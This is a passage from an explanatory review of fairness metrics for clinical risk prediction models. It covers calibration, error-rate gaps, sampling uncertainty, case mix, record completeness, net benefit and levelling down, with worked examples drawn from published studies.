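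Xu and colleagues treat values of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 as low, medium and high disparity for all four measures. This shared scale is misleading because a value of 0.05 reflects a difference in missed cases for equal opportunity, but a mixture of missed cases and false alarms for EDDI.

They also propose the mean predicted probability difference (MPPD), which needs no threshold. It matches patients who are similar in clinical features such as age, other illnesses and type of surgery, then averages the absolute difference between their predicted risks. The average difference was 7.4 points for pairs of White patients and 11.9 points for pairs of one White and one Asian patient, the largest figure for any group compared with White patients. Asian patients also had the largest equalised-odds difference, tied with the "other" group. Hispanic patients had the smallest equalised-odds difference after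 White patients, and their MPPD was 7.4 points, the same as between White patients.

Agreement of this kind makes it more likely that the model treats Asian patients differently. But MPPD uses absolute differences, so it does not show whether their predicted risks were too high or too low. It also can't show whose prediction was right. If delirium were more common in one group than the matched features suggest, a correct model would have a high MPPD. Only a comparison with observed outcomes, such as a calibration curve for each group, could show whether the predictions were right.

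When the researchers trained the model without race and ethnicity, the MPPD fell for most pairs of groups, and the AUROC fell only from 0.78 to 0.77. Leaving out demographic data reduced performance much less here than in the FairEHR-CLP study.

### A calibrated score with uneven errors

The clearest real example of good calibration alongside unequal errors is SPARRA, a Scottish score that estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission in the following year. Public Health Scotland calculates it every month for about 80% of the population, and general practitioners use it to choose patients who might benefit from care before a crisis. In *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics*, Thoma, Rogers and colleagues examined the third version, in use since 2012, for about 4.3 million people. The outcome was an emergency admission or death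 within a year of 1 May 2016.

Researchers compared a clinical prediction score across groups defined by sex, age, deprivation, ethnicity, urban or rural address, and mainland or island residence. The score was well calibrated in all of them, though missing records left some doubt about ethnicity. Its error rates, calculated at every cut-off from 1% to 99%, varied widely between groups.

Thoma and colleagues use "false negatives" to mean the false omission rate, the share of people below the cut-off who are later admitted. They use "false positives" to mean the false discovery rate, the share of people at or above the cut-off who are not admitted, which is one minus the positive predictive value. These are different from the FNR and FPR used in equal opportunity and equalised odds, and a conclusion based on one pair of rates can reverse under the other.

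People over 65 had a higher false omission rate than people under 25, meaning that those who scored below the cut-off were more likely to be admitted. But older people also had much higher scores, so a given cut-off would probably catch a larger share of their admissions. The invented figures below show the same pattern for a perfectly calibrated score with a 10% cut-off.

| | Over 65 | Under 25 |
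|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| At or above the cut-off | 700, of whom 210 admitted | 50, of whom 10 admitted |
| Below the cut-off | 300, of whom 21 admitted | 950, of whom 38 admitted |
| False omission rate | 7% | 4% |
| False discovery rate | 70% | 80% |
| FNR | 9% | 79% |
| FPR | 64% | 4% |

The score performs worse for the older group on false omission rate, but far worse for the younger group on FNR, because it misses 38 of their 48 admissions. An equal-opportunity comparison would therefore show worse performance for the younger group, whereas Thoma and colleagues' "false negative rate" shows worse performance for the older group.

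For a calibrated score, the false omission rate is the average score of the people below the cut-off, and the false discovery rate is one minus the average score of the people above it. Both rates can therefore differ between groups without any fault in the score. Some of the real differences fit this explanation well. People under 25, rural residents and islanders had higher false discovery rates and lower false omission rates than the groups they were compared with, as they would if their scores were lower on both sides of the cut-off.

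Thoma and colleagues tested how much of each difference came from age, sex and deprivation by recalculating the rates as if the groups had the same mix of all three. The gap in false omission rates between town and country shrank, while the gap between the mainland and the islands grew. The differences in false discovery rates barely changed, so something else must explain them.

The causes of admission are one possible explanation. Among people with a score below 10% who were nevertheless admitted or died, external causes such as accidents, assault and self-harm were over-represented, especially among men and people under 25. Hospital and prescription records contain little information that helps predict these events. Respiratory admissions were under-represented because they more often follow a long history of illness, which the records contain. Heart and circulatory admissions were relatively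 easy to predict in the population as a whole but relatively hard to predict in people over 65.

The results for ethnicity are the least reliable. Ethnicity was missing for 11.5% of people, whose average age was 62, compared with 41 for White people and 39 for non-White people. The AUROC was lower in both ethnic groups than in the whole cohort. This can happen because the overall AUROC also includes the older people with no recorded ethnicity and compares patients from different groups.

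Thoma and colleagues argue against changing the score to equalise errors, because this would make it worse at predicting admissions with no obvious benefit to the population's health. The argument is strong if a general practitioner wants to find the people most likely to be admitted, but weaker if the aim is to prevent admissions, because the people at highest risk are not always the ones whom extra care can help most. The study could not address this because it did not look at what doctors did with the scores.

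### Training for equal error rates

Results from FairEHR-CLP and FAME suggest that a developer can reduce disparities with little or no loss of accuracy. An earlier and much larger experiment, *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020), found the opposite. Pfohl and colleagues trained models to predict death in hospital, a long stay and readmission within 30 days, using data on 198,644 patients from Stanford, about 8.1 million from the insurance database Optum and 26,170 from MIMIC-III. They defined groups by sex, by race and ethnicity, or by age, and tested 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute.

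For each combination, they trained a series of models with an objective like FAME's, replacing EDDI with a penalty for violating a fairness criterion and varying the penalty's weight. They tried six versions of the penalty, based on demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds. All six compared predicted risks directly, without a threshold. Under equal opportunity, for example, the predicted risks of patients who had the outcome should have the same distribution in every group. Such penalties avoid the zero gradient of a penalty based on error counts.

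They then checked what the penalties did to other measures, including two kinds of calibration error. Absolute calibration error is the average squared distance between the predicted risk and the observed rate, estimated with a smooth curve. Relative calibration error compares a group's curve with the curve for everyone:

RCEₖ = average over patients in group k of [gₖ(s) − g(s)]²,

where gₖ(s) is the observed rate in group k at predicted risk s, and g(s) is the rate among all patients. The relative error measures departures from sufficiency, so it ignores miscalibration that all the groups share. Like EDDI, the relative error uses the whole population as its reference, so the largest group tends to look best.

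The penalties made performance worse within groups in nearly every experiment. Groups therefore became more equal mostly because predictions got worse, and patients in the groups that the models had served badly seldom benefited. The effects on calibration and on ranking across groups varied by database, outcome and attribute, so training a model for equal error rates did not reliably improve or worsen its calibration gap.

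The impossibility theorems explain part of this, but the experiment also shows that standard methods for meeting even one criterion usually reduce accuracy on ordinary clinical data at realistic sample sizes. Pfohl and colleagues concluded that fairness criteria calculated only from predictions and outcomes lack the context needed to explain why health disparities arise or to judge whether a penalty would reduce them.

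The newer results do not overturn this. Wang and colleagues measured performance with AUROC and F1, and Hooman and colleagues used AUROC and the area under the precision–recall curve. None of these metrics assesses calibration, and neither study compared calibration between groups, where Pfohl and colleagues found effects that varied from case to case.

FAME's predicted risks are probably miscalibrated because Hooman and colleagues weighted each class by the inverse of its size, to stop the model from ignoring the rarer class. In the ventilation task, this weighting turns a true risk of 90% into a prediction of about 50%. Xu and colleagues added artificial patients with delirium to their training data, which also tends to push predicted risks away from the true ones. Such rebalancing may be harmless when a hospital only needs to rank patients. If doctors are to read the output as a risk,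 someone must first recalibrate it and then check its calibration in each group.

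## How much of a measured gap is chance, case mix or faulty records?

A gap between two groups can come from the model, small samples, differences between the patients or incomplete records. The right response depends on the cause, because recalibrating the model doesn't help if the gap was due to chance and can do harm if the records were wrong.

### Chance

The true positive rate (TPR) uses only patients who have the outcome, so the precision of an equal-opportunity gap depends mostly on the number of cases in the smallest group. If a model catches a share p of n cases, the standard error of the measured TPR is √(p(1 − p)/n). The true rate probably lies within about two standard errors of the measured one.

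| Cases | Caught | Standard error | 95% interval for the TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 11.0 points | 39% to 78% |
| 400 | 240 | 2.4 points | 55% to 65% |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which is more accurate than the two-standard-error rule in small samples. At the Boston study's sepsis rate, 20 cases correspond to about 600 hospital stays and 400 cases to about 12,000.

A large comparison group doesn't make up for a small one. If a model caught 75% of 400 cases in one group and 60% of 20 in the other, the gap would be 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −7 to 37. Nearly all of the interval's width comes from the group with 20 cases.

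Analysts often estimate this uncertainty by resampling. A bootstrap recalculates the gap a few thousand times, each time on patients drawn at random, with replacement, from each group. The middle 95% of the results form an interval. A permutation test repeatedly shuffles the group labels among the patients and recalculates the gap, to estimate how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one. For a TPR gap, the analyst shuffles labels only among patients with the outcome, because shuffling everyone would mix in any difference in prevalence. In the example, about one in five shuffles of the 420 cases' labels gives a gap of 15 points or more, so the data are compatible with a model that has the same TPR in both groups.

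They are also compatible with a serious disparity. Roy and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the smallest gap that a test could reliably detect. For an 80% chance of detection, their formula is

minimum detectable gap = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of cases in the smallest group and p is a typical rate, which they set at 30%. The result is 41 points for 20 cases and 9 points for 400.

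One study used simulated data, with 12,000 artificial patients for each of 16 diseases and 15 attributes such as race, income and insurance. Because the researchers built the disparities into the data, the results show how audit tests behave, not how large gaps are in real hospitals. The equalised-odds gap averaged 27 points for race and 19 for food security. The smaller food-security gap was statistically significant for all 16 diseases, but the race gap was significant for only 11 because the smallest racial group had about nine cases. The 11-point age gap was not significant for any disease, but the test could not reliably detect age gaps smaller than 33 points.

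Chance also affects monitoring over time. Roy and colleagues simulated an alarm that adds up each period's excess over the usual gap and goes off when the total passes a limit. At a middle setting, it caught 40 of 48 deteriorations and gave 27 false alarms. All 27 false alarms came from one of the three random draws of patients, and seven of the eight missed deteriorations came from another draw. A limit that works on one hospital's data may therefore do badly on another's.

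### Why an even model scores above zero

Suppose a model's true TPR is 60% in each of five groups. The measured rates will still differ by chance, and because the largest difference between them can't be negative, chance can only raise it above zero. With 20 cases per group, the largest difference would average about 25 points. With 400 cases per group, it would average about 6 points, and with ten groups of 20 cases, about 34.

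*De-biasing "bias" measurement* works out the size of this effect for the variance, the square of the standard deviation:

average measured variance = true variance + average squared standard error of the group rates.

To correct for this, the analyst estimates the second term, which is p(1 − p)/n for a rate p based on n patients, and subtracts it, reporting zero if the result is negative. The earlier model X caught 80% of cases in four groups and 50% in a fifth. The standard deviation of its group rates is 13.4 points, calculated with the K − 1 divisor that the correction requires. The correction reduces this to 9.5 points with 20 cases per group, but only to 13.2 with 400.

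Putting a bootstrap interval around the corrected figure brings the problem back, because each resample adds a second layer of chance variation to the first. The paper's "double-corrected" version subtracts 2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n² for each group, using the rate in the resample. In simulations with 100 groups of 50 people, nominal 95% intervals contained the true variance this often:

| Method | Model with equal rates | Model with unequal rates |
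|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0% | 15% |
| Corrected once | 0% | 68% |
| Corrected twice | 99.7% | 95% |

A model that predicted income from US census data appeared to have clearly different true positive rates by race and by age. With the double correction, the intervals for these gaps included zero. The upward bias also distorts comparisons between attributes, because a model tends to look less fair on the attribute with more small groups.

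The sign-agnostic EDDI has the same bias because it squares each deviation. If a model's true error rate is 12% in each of three groups of 600, 300 and 100 patients, its sign-agnostic EDDI will typically be about 1% instead of zero. A published score of 1% or 2% from a small test set may therefore be mostly noise.

### Many groups, and groups that nobody listed

Crossing four age bands with five racial groups gives 20 groups. A hospital with 400 cases spread evenly has 20 in each. Suppose there are no real gaps between the groups. If the hospital tests every group at the usual 5% level and the tests are independent, it has a 64% chance of at least one false finding. If it compares every pair, it runs 190 tests, and on average nine or ten will be significant by chance.

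The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. Both make real gaps harder to detect. With 20 cases per group, a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests raises the minimum detectable gap from 41 points to about 56. It therefore helps to choose a few crossed groups in advance and report the rest with intervals but without drawing conclusions from them. In the simulations by Roy and colleagues, race crossed with insurance had the largest gap, 70 points, but the smallest of its groups averaged three cases. They had not planned tests for crossed groups and drew no conclusion from this gap.

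Searching the data for badly served groups creates still more comparisons, so the patients used to find a group should not be the ones used to measure it. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used separate images for the two steps. They trained a network to detect an enlarged heart on 178,684 chest X-rays from Stanford. They then clustered another 22,263 images into 15 groups, using the network's predictions and a general-purpose vision model's description of each image. Finally, they assigned 22,281 unseen images to these groups and compared each group with all the other images, using a Bonferroni correction.

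Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups and from 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded features such as sex, race, age and type of X-ray. Accuracy differed significantly from the rest in 11 of the 15 discovered groups and 8 of the 17 recorded ones. In one discovered group, made up largely of men with a high body mass index, the network detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts.

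The clustering method partly explains the most extreme results. It used the network's predictions, so some groups consist mainly of patients with high scores. In one of these groups, the network flagged 98% of the patients with an enlarged heart but also 98% of those without one, as expected in any group where it flags most patients. The groups also changed when the researchers used a model trained on biomedical data to describe the images, which revealed groups linked to lung disease and older age that were absent from the first clustering.

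The researchers also retrained the network using one discovered group, in which pacemakers were common. On images with pacemakers, balanced accuracy (the average of the TPR and the share of well patients correctly cleared) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

### Bias, variance and noise

A gap too large to be chance in the test data may still have more than one source in the model and its training data. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split such a gap into three parts. They imagine training the same kind of model many times on different samples of patients. The "main prediction" for a patient is the one most of these models make. The "optimal prediction" is the best possible from the recorded variables.

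- Noise is the error that remains with the optimal prediction, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes.
- Bias is the error from main predictions that differ from the optimal ones.
- Variance is the error from individual models that differ from the main prediction.

If N, B and V are the averages of these parts in groups 0 and 1, the gap in error rates is

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|.

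The same split works for the FNR and the FPR. (For yes-or-no predictions, the noise and variance parts carry weights. Variance counts as negative where the main prediction is wrong, for example, because a model that departs from it is then right.)

Suppose every patient in two groups has recorded variables that imply a 30% risk of death. The optimal prediction is survival, which is wrong for 30% of them. Group A supplied most of the training data, and one in ten models trained on different samples predicts death for its patients, so their average error rate is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70% = 34%. Group B supplied little, and one in four models predicts death for its patients, so their average error rate is 40%. The six-point gap comes from variance, and more training patients from Group B would reduce it.

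If the model were too simple to fit group B, it might predict death for every patient in B, no matter how many it was trained on. The resulting 70% error rate would be due to bias. Noise would differ between the groups if the hospital had a blood test that sorted patients into true risks of 5% and 80%, but recorded the results only for group A. The lowest possible error rate would then be 10% in A and still 30% in B.

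| Source of the gap | How to look for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Retrain on resampled data and see how much the predictions change | More patients from the badly served group |
| Bias | Compare the gap across different types of model | A richer model |
| Noise | See whether the gap remains as the training data grow | Better variables |

Variance is easy to measure, but bias and noise are difficult to separate. Noise is the same for any two models that use the same variables, so a difference between their subgroup gaps must come from bias or variance. Chen and colleagues also prove that if noise differs between groups, a developer can close the gap only by adding variables or by making some predictions worse than they need to be.

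To estimate what more data would achieve, they trained models on samples of increasing size and fitted the curve

error = αn^(−β) + δ,

where n is the number of training patients and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. In a test on census income data, the gap in FNR between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people.

Their clinical experiment predicted death in hospital for 25,879 adults in intensive care, using only notes from the first 48 hours, with an AUROC of 0.81. Error rates differed between the five ethnic groups and were lowest for Hispanic patients, although White patients made up 71% of the data. Hispanic and Black patients had quite different error rates despite similar death rates (10.3% and 10.9%). More training data lowered the error in every group and narrowed some of the gaps.

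The researchers then sorted the notes by topic and found much larger gaps among particular kinds of patient.

| Notes about | Hispanic | White | Asian | Black | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 12% | 19% | 22% | 25% | 30% |
| Heart and artery disease | 4% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 20% |

For cancer patients, the learning curves suggested that more data of the same kind would not help every group, so the researchers recommended adding laboratory results and fuller histories. That conclusion is plausible, but the exact figures are uncertain because each test set held only about a fifth of the dataset's 832 Hispanic and 583 Asian patients, and only some of those had cancer. Averaging over 50 random splits of the same patients doesn't remove that uncertainty. Some of the difference between groups may also reflect death rates, which were highest in the "other" group, at 18.4%.

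Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, give a reason to check variance before trying to fix a gap. They trained 101 models on resampled versions of the COMPAS data on reoffending. For about half of the defendants, two random models agreed less than 70% of the time, and for nearly a quarter the prediction was close to a coin flip. Across the standard fairness datasets, they found most gaps were small after allowing for this variation. Those datasets cover subjects such as income and reoffending, so the result may not hold for hospital models, but a developer can easily repeat the check.

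Extra patients usually have to come from another source, and adding them can make a model less accurate for some subgroups. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, trained models on 1,000 intensive care patients from each of 12 US hospitals and then added 1,000 from another hospital. At one hospital, every addition raised accuracy overall and for White and Black patients but lowered it for patients recorded as "other". They tried choosing the source by the highest share of patients from the target group, the largest number of them, or the closest match to the hospital's own patients, but none of these rules reliably predicted which additions would help.

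One quantity that did track accuracy was the difference between the share of a group that the model flagged and the share that had the outcome. Some of this link is arithmetic, because the difference can never exceed the error rate. A hospital also needs its own patients' outcomes to calculate the difference, and with those it could test each source directly.

These results are noisy too. In a second dataset, adding emergency patients to a model for urgent admissions lowered accuracy by 4.2 points for Black patients and raised it by 1.6 points for White patients. The urgent data contained only 17 Black patients, so the drop amounts to less than one patient.

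Tan and colleagues concluded that adding data and then recalibrating the models usually worked best, but their averages support this less clearly. The worst choice of data source lowered accuracy for Black patients by 5.9 points with recalibration and 4.1 without it, and for "other" patients by 13.0 points with it and 3.4 without. Only White patients did better in the worst case when the models were recalibrated. In the simulations by Roy and colleagues, recalibrating each group separately improved calibration in 33 of 48 runs but narrowed the equalised-odds gap in only 19. Setting a separate threshold for each group narrowed that gap in all 48, from 51 points to 22 on average.

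### Case mix and selection

As in case 3, even a correct model can have unequal error rates if groups differ in their mix of patients. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* uses causal diagrams to work out which gaps to expect. In the simplest diagram, living conditions that differ between groups affect blood pressure, which affects stroke risk, and no other path connects group to stroke.

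Suppose blood pressure differs between groups, but patients with the same blood pressure have the same risk regardless of group. A model that predicts this risk correctly is calibrated in every group, and adding group as a predictor would not improve it. Its TPR, FPR and error rate will still generally differ between groups because their blood pressures differ.

The weighting method from case 3 measures how much of a gap this explains:

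unexplained gap = error rate in the group − error rate in all patients, reweighted to match the group.

Suppose the model is wrong for 5% of patients with normal blood pressure and 25% of those with high blood pressure. High blood pressure affects 20% of all patients and 60% of group B. The overall error rate is 9%, and reweighting all patients to match B's share of high blood pressure raises it to 17%. If B's actual error rate is 17%, the difference in blood pressure explains the whole eight-point gap between B and the overall rate. If B's rate is 23%, it explains eight of the 14 points and leaves six unexplained.

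If smoking also raises the risk of stroke, is more common in group B and is missing from the records, two patients with the same blood pressure can have different risks. A model that doesn't include the patient's group will then understate risk in B, and reweighting by blood pressure won't explain the gap. The remedy is to record smoking or, if that isn't possible, to include group in the model.

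Equalised odds holds automatically only when the disease causes the measurements, as an infection causes fever, and does so in the same way in every group. The groups may differ only in how common the disease is, and the model must not use group as an input.

A gap that disappears after reweighting can still be harmful. In the example, the model may be wrong for 25% of patients with high blood pressure because it learned from too few of them, and the test can't distinguish this from risk that nobody could predict. The test is also uninformative when the inputs nearly reveal a patient's group, because there are then few comparable patients in other groups. The paper reports results only for simulated and census data, so it doesn't provide an estimate of how much case mix explains in hospitals.

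Selection is harder to detect because it concerns patients who are missing from the data. A well-fitted model's risks still apply to everyone if entry to the dataset depends only on the model's inputs, but not if it depends on the outcome. In one of the paper's simulations, the dataset included 80% of the people without the outcome in each group, but only half of those with the outcome in one group and a quarter in the other. People with a true risk of 30% would then have an apparent risk of 21% in the first group and 12% in the second. A model trained on these data would look perfectly calibrated in both groups while understating risk in both, and more so in the second.

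This kind of selection doesn't bias TPR or FPR as long as severity plays no part, because an analyst calculates them separately for people with and without the outcome. But if only the sickest members of one group reach the hospital, and severe disease is easier to detect, the model's TPR for that group will look too high. An analyst can't identify the missing patients from the hospital's data alone and needs an outside source, such as a disease registry, insurance claims or death records.

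### Records

Under-recorded diagnoses distort each measure differently. Suppose a model performs equally well in two groups of 1,000 patients. In each group, 200 patients have a disease, the model flags 160 of them and 80 of the 800 without it, and its predicted risks are correct. Now suppose group B's records omit a quarter of the diagnoses, perhaps because other clinics made them. The effect on each measure depends on which diagnoses are missing.

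| Group B | True figures | Diagnoses missing at random | Diagnoses missing mostly for patients the model didn't flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Of these, flagged | 160 | 120 | 140 |
| TPR | 80% | 80% | 93% |
| FPR | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| Error rate | 12% | 15% | 11% |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When the diagnoses are missing at random, the TPR is right, but some correct flags count as false alarms, so the FPR rises. The third column may be more realistic, because patients who seldom visit the hospital have fewer recorded diagnoses and less data to raise their scores. In that column, the model seems to catch more disease in B than in A, so A would look like the disadvantaged group in an equal-opportunity audit.

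In both columns the model appears to overestimate B's risk. A hospital that recalibrated it to the records would multiply B's predicted risks by about three quarters. The model would then look perfectly calibrated, but a patient with a true risk of 12% would get a prediction of 9% and miss a treatment given at 10% or above. A model trained on these records could underestimate B's risk in the same way if its inputs revealed which patients belonged to B.

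Researchers can check for faulty records by comparing them with a second source. *The impact of electronic health records (EHR) data continuity* does this for patients in a mostly Floridian research network by linking hospital records to Medicaid and Medicare claims. For each patient, the researchers averaged the share of outpatient visits and the share of hospital stays in the claims that also appeared in the hospital records. Among 24,043 patients with type 2 diabetes, only 25% had an average of 20% or more.

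About 39% of Hispanic patients and 35% of Black patients reached the 20% completeness mark, compared with 20% of White patients. Insurance accounts for much of this difference, since 40% of Medicaid patients reached the mark but only 11% of Medicare patients did. Analysts should therefore measure completeness in each group before assuming that a minority's records are less complete. Calculating the gap separately for patients with more and less complete records would show whether completeness affects it.

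A measured gap can also depend on how the outcome is defined. The researchers identified 24,043 patients with diabetes from diagnosis codes, 12,458 from a code plus a prescription, and 4,092 from a code plus a high blood sugar test. Only 802 patients met all three definitions. Hispanic patients made up 16.3% of the code-plus-prescription group and 11.6% of the code-plus-test group. A gap that appears under one definition but not another may come from how the hospital records the disease.

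Records of group membership can also be wrong. Suppose a model's TPR is 80% in group A and 50% in group B, and a fifth of the cases labelled B really belong to A. The measured TPR for B will be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%, so the measured gap will be 24 points instead of 30. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) studies the case where race is missing and analysts estimate it statistically. One common method had AUROCs above 0.9 for most groups but only 0.61 and 0.77 for the two smallest. The paper suggests recalculating the disparity under a range of assumptions about the estimates' accuracy.

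An automated test for the cause of a gap would save much of this work, and Roy and colleagues tried to build one. It uses two measures. The first is how much a model's predictions change when an analyst replaces features that stand in for group membership, such as those linked to poor access to care, with values typical of the better-served group. The second is how much more the predictions and recorded outcomes disagree in the affected group than elsewhere. The test compares both measures with their values in matched data without a disparity, then attributes the gap to either the model or the labels.

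Roy and colleagues' method gave the correct answer in all 144 simulated cases that fitted its assumptions. When they simulated model and label faults together, it attributed the disparity to the model in 21 of 48 runs and to the labels in 27. When they gave it the wrong features to check, it reported no material disparity in 36 of 48 runs and attributed the disparity to the labels in the other 12, although the model was at fault in all of them. Real hospitals also have no matched data without a disparity to use for comparison.

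## Which measure should guide which clinical decision?

A gap between two groups doesn't show whether patients in either group are better off with a model than without it. A model can help both groups despite making more errors in one, and equally many errors in both groups don't guarantee that it helps either. Before using a model, a hospital also needs to know how much good and harm decisions based on it do in each group.

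### Net benefit

Net benefit counts the sick patients whom a model flags and subtracts the well patients it flags, weighted by the harm of a needless treatment. Per patient in a group, it is

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × w.

Sensitivity is the TPR, 1 − specificity is the FPR, and the weight w is the odds at the decision threshold t, which equals t/(1 − t).

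The choice of threshold t determines the weight w. At a risk of exactly t, treating and not treating are equally good, so t × (benefit of treating a sick patient) equals (1 − t) × (harm of treating a well patient). The weight is the harm divided by the benefit, so w = t/(1 − t). At a threshold of 50%, w is 1 and one needless treatment cancels out one useful treatment. At a threshold of 10%, w is 1/9.

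Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. A useful model has to do better than that, and better than treating everybody, which has a net benefit of prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × w.

The formula gives the net benefits mentioned earlier for the two groups whose risks the model predicts correctly, with a threshold of 50% and error rates of 8.5% in group A and 19% in group B:

- group A: 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02
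- group B: 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08

Group B's gain is equivalent to treating eight more sick patients per 100 with no false alarms. Treating everyone would do more harm than good in both groups, with net benefits of −0.79 in A and −0.46 in B.

Net benefit has a drawback for comparing groups. Treating nobody scores zero in every group, although it leaves more people ill in a group with more disease. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore add the share of people without the outcome:

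subgroup net benefit = (1 − prevalence) + λ × net benefit,

where λ is the proportion of outcomes that the treatment prevents. The result is 1 if nobody has the outcome, and 0 if everybody has it and nobody gets treatment. If treatment prevented half of the outcomes in the example, the score would rise from 0.73 to 0.77 in group B and from 0.895 to 0.905 in group A. The difference between the groups would shrink from 16.5 to 13.5 percentage points, so the model would reduce the inequality in health even though its error rates are unequal.

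### Levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call it "levelling down" when a developer achieves fairness by making groups worse off instead of helping the group that the model serves badly. The two ways of equalising the TPR between groups A and B described earlier each lower one group's net benefit.

| Policy | TPR, A | TPR, B | Net benefit, A | Net benefit, B |
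|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 50% threshold for both | 57% | 89% | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Flag fewer high-risk patients in B | 57% | 57% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Flag more low-risk patients in A | 89% | 89% | −0.58 | 0.08 |

The second policy leaves about 170 more sick patients in B untreated and helps nobody in A. The third treats about 5,070 more healthy patients in A, which is worse for A than having no model.

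Pfohl and colleagues found levelling down on real data in their 2022 study of statin treatment. They trained models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on the insurance records of 5.8 million US adults aged 40 to 75. They then calculated the net benefit of starting statins at a risk of 7.5% or 20%, assuming the drugs lower everyone's risk by 27.5%. They penalised some of the models for violating equalised odds, raising the penalty's weight in steps from 0.01 to 10.

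The weakest penalties hardly changed net benefit and slightly improved calibration, because the unpenalized model had overestimated risk. The strongest penalties made the error rates nearly equal but lowered net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. The strongly penalized models gave most patients a risk close to the average, which was too high for low-risk patients and too low for high-risk ones. Moving the threshold to correct for this recovered most of the lost benefit, but the error rates then differed between groups at least as much as they had without a penalty.

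The researchers also tried training a separate model for each group, penalising differences in AUROC, and training to improve performance in the worst-served group. After they adjusted thresholds for miscalibration, no method gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training on all patients. They concluded that developers should aim for models that predict well and are calibrated in every group, and should set the threshold according to the benefits and harms of treatment.

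That conclusion assumes that the recorded outcomes are equally accurate in every group and that doctors can treat everyone above the threshold. The ten-year outcome was also unknown for about 82% of the patients, so most of the net benefit estimates depend on how well the researchers reweighted the remaining 18% to represent all the patients.

### Diabetes prevention in four ethnic groups

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied their measure to 477,558 people in UK Biobank, a research database of volunteers. They predicted each person's five-year risk of type 2 diabetes, so that doctors could refer those with a risk of 15% or more to a diet and exercise programme. They set λ at 0.58 because one such programme had reduced the risk of diabetes by 58% in a trial.

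The table gives subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people for a model that included ethnicity as a predictor.

| Group | Nobody referred | Model used | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The first column implies that about 2% of White participants and 6% of Asian participants developed diabetes. The model helped every group, especially those where diabetes was most common. It reduced the difference between White and Asian participants from 421 to 373, a fall of 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). Almost nine tenths of the difference remained, because a referral programme can't remove the causes of the higher risk.

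Without ethnicity as a predictor, the model underestimated risk in the Asian, Black and "other" groups. Its subgroup net benefit for Asian participants was 32 lower, which cancelled more than half of their gain. In this study, leaving out ethnicity mostly harmed the group with the highest risk, even though it may look like equal treatment.

The researchers also tested a policy of referring a random 5% of people. They report that it narrowed the difference between White and Asian participants by 25 but left both groups worse off than referring nobody. (With λ at 0.58, the formula gives a narrowing of about 14. The reported 25 matches a calculation without λ, but both groups lose in either case.) A hospital that chose policies only by the size of the gap would therefore prefer random referral to no programme.

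The results for the smaller groups are less precise because Asian participants made up only 2.1% of the sample and Black participants 1.6%. The researchers also developed and tested the models on the same people. They applied a statistical correction for the optimism this causes, but the gains could still be smaller elsewhere.

### The egalitarian reply

Critics of levelling down say that reducing inequality is not an improvement if nobody becomes better off. *Egalitarian nonconsequentialism and the levelling down objection* (2018) describes the standard reply that equality is one value among several, so levelling down can be better in one respect and still be wrong overall. The article argues that this reply is inadequate. *Total lockdown and fairness towards the sufferer* (2024) concerns proposals to lock down only the elderly during the COVID-19 pandemic. It defends egalitarians and argues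 that levelling down can preserve something valuable.

Another egalitarian reply focuses more on how an institution treats people than on how well off they end up. Suppose a hospital adopts a tool it knows works poorly for patients it has neglected for years. Those patients could reasonably object even if the tool helps them slightly, because the hospital has again designed its care around others.

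These replies give a reason to care about gaps, but they don't justify every way of closing one. In the two-group example, someone who values equality for its own sake would still have to explain why equality is worth leaving about 170 sick patients untreated. Improving the tool for the neglected group is also a better answer to the objection to neglect.

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, point out that models usually get worse as patients and records change, and that a group which benefits less at the start might be the first to lose out. They suggest setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group instead of pursuing equality regardless of the consequences. As with worst-group performance, levelling down does not help a model meet this minimum.

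### How a review judged the measures

Matos and colleagues searched five databases for work published between 2014 and 2024, screened 820 records and found 63 fairness metrics in 42 studies. Only 19 of the metrics came from healthcare. Thirty-three require a threshold, and just one, subgroup net benefit, measures clinical usefulness. The reviewers rated each metric "recommended if" it meets a condition, "use with caution" or "inadvisable".

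| Measure | Verdict | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| EDDI, accuracy gap, error rate ratio | Inadvisable | Treat all errors alike and depend on one threshold |
| Equalised-odds gap as one number | Inadvisable | No clear way to combine its two rates |
| Standard deviation, coefficient of variation or entropy index of TPRs | Inadvisable | Too complex and hard to interpret |
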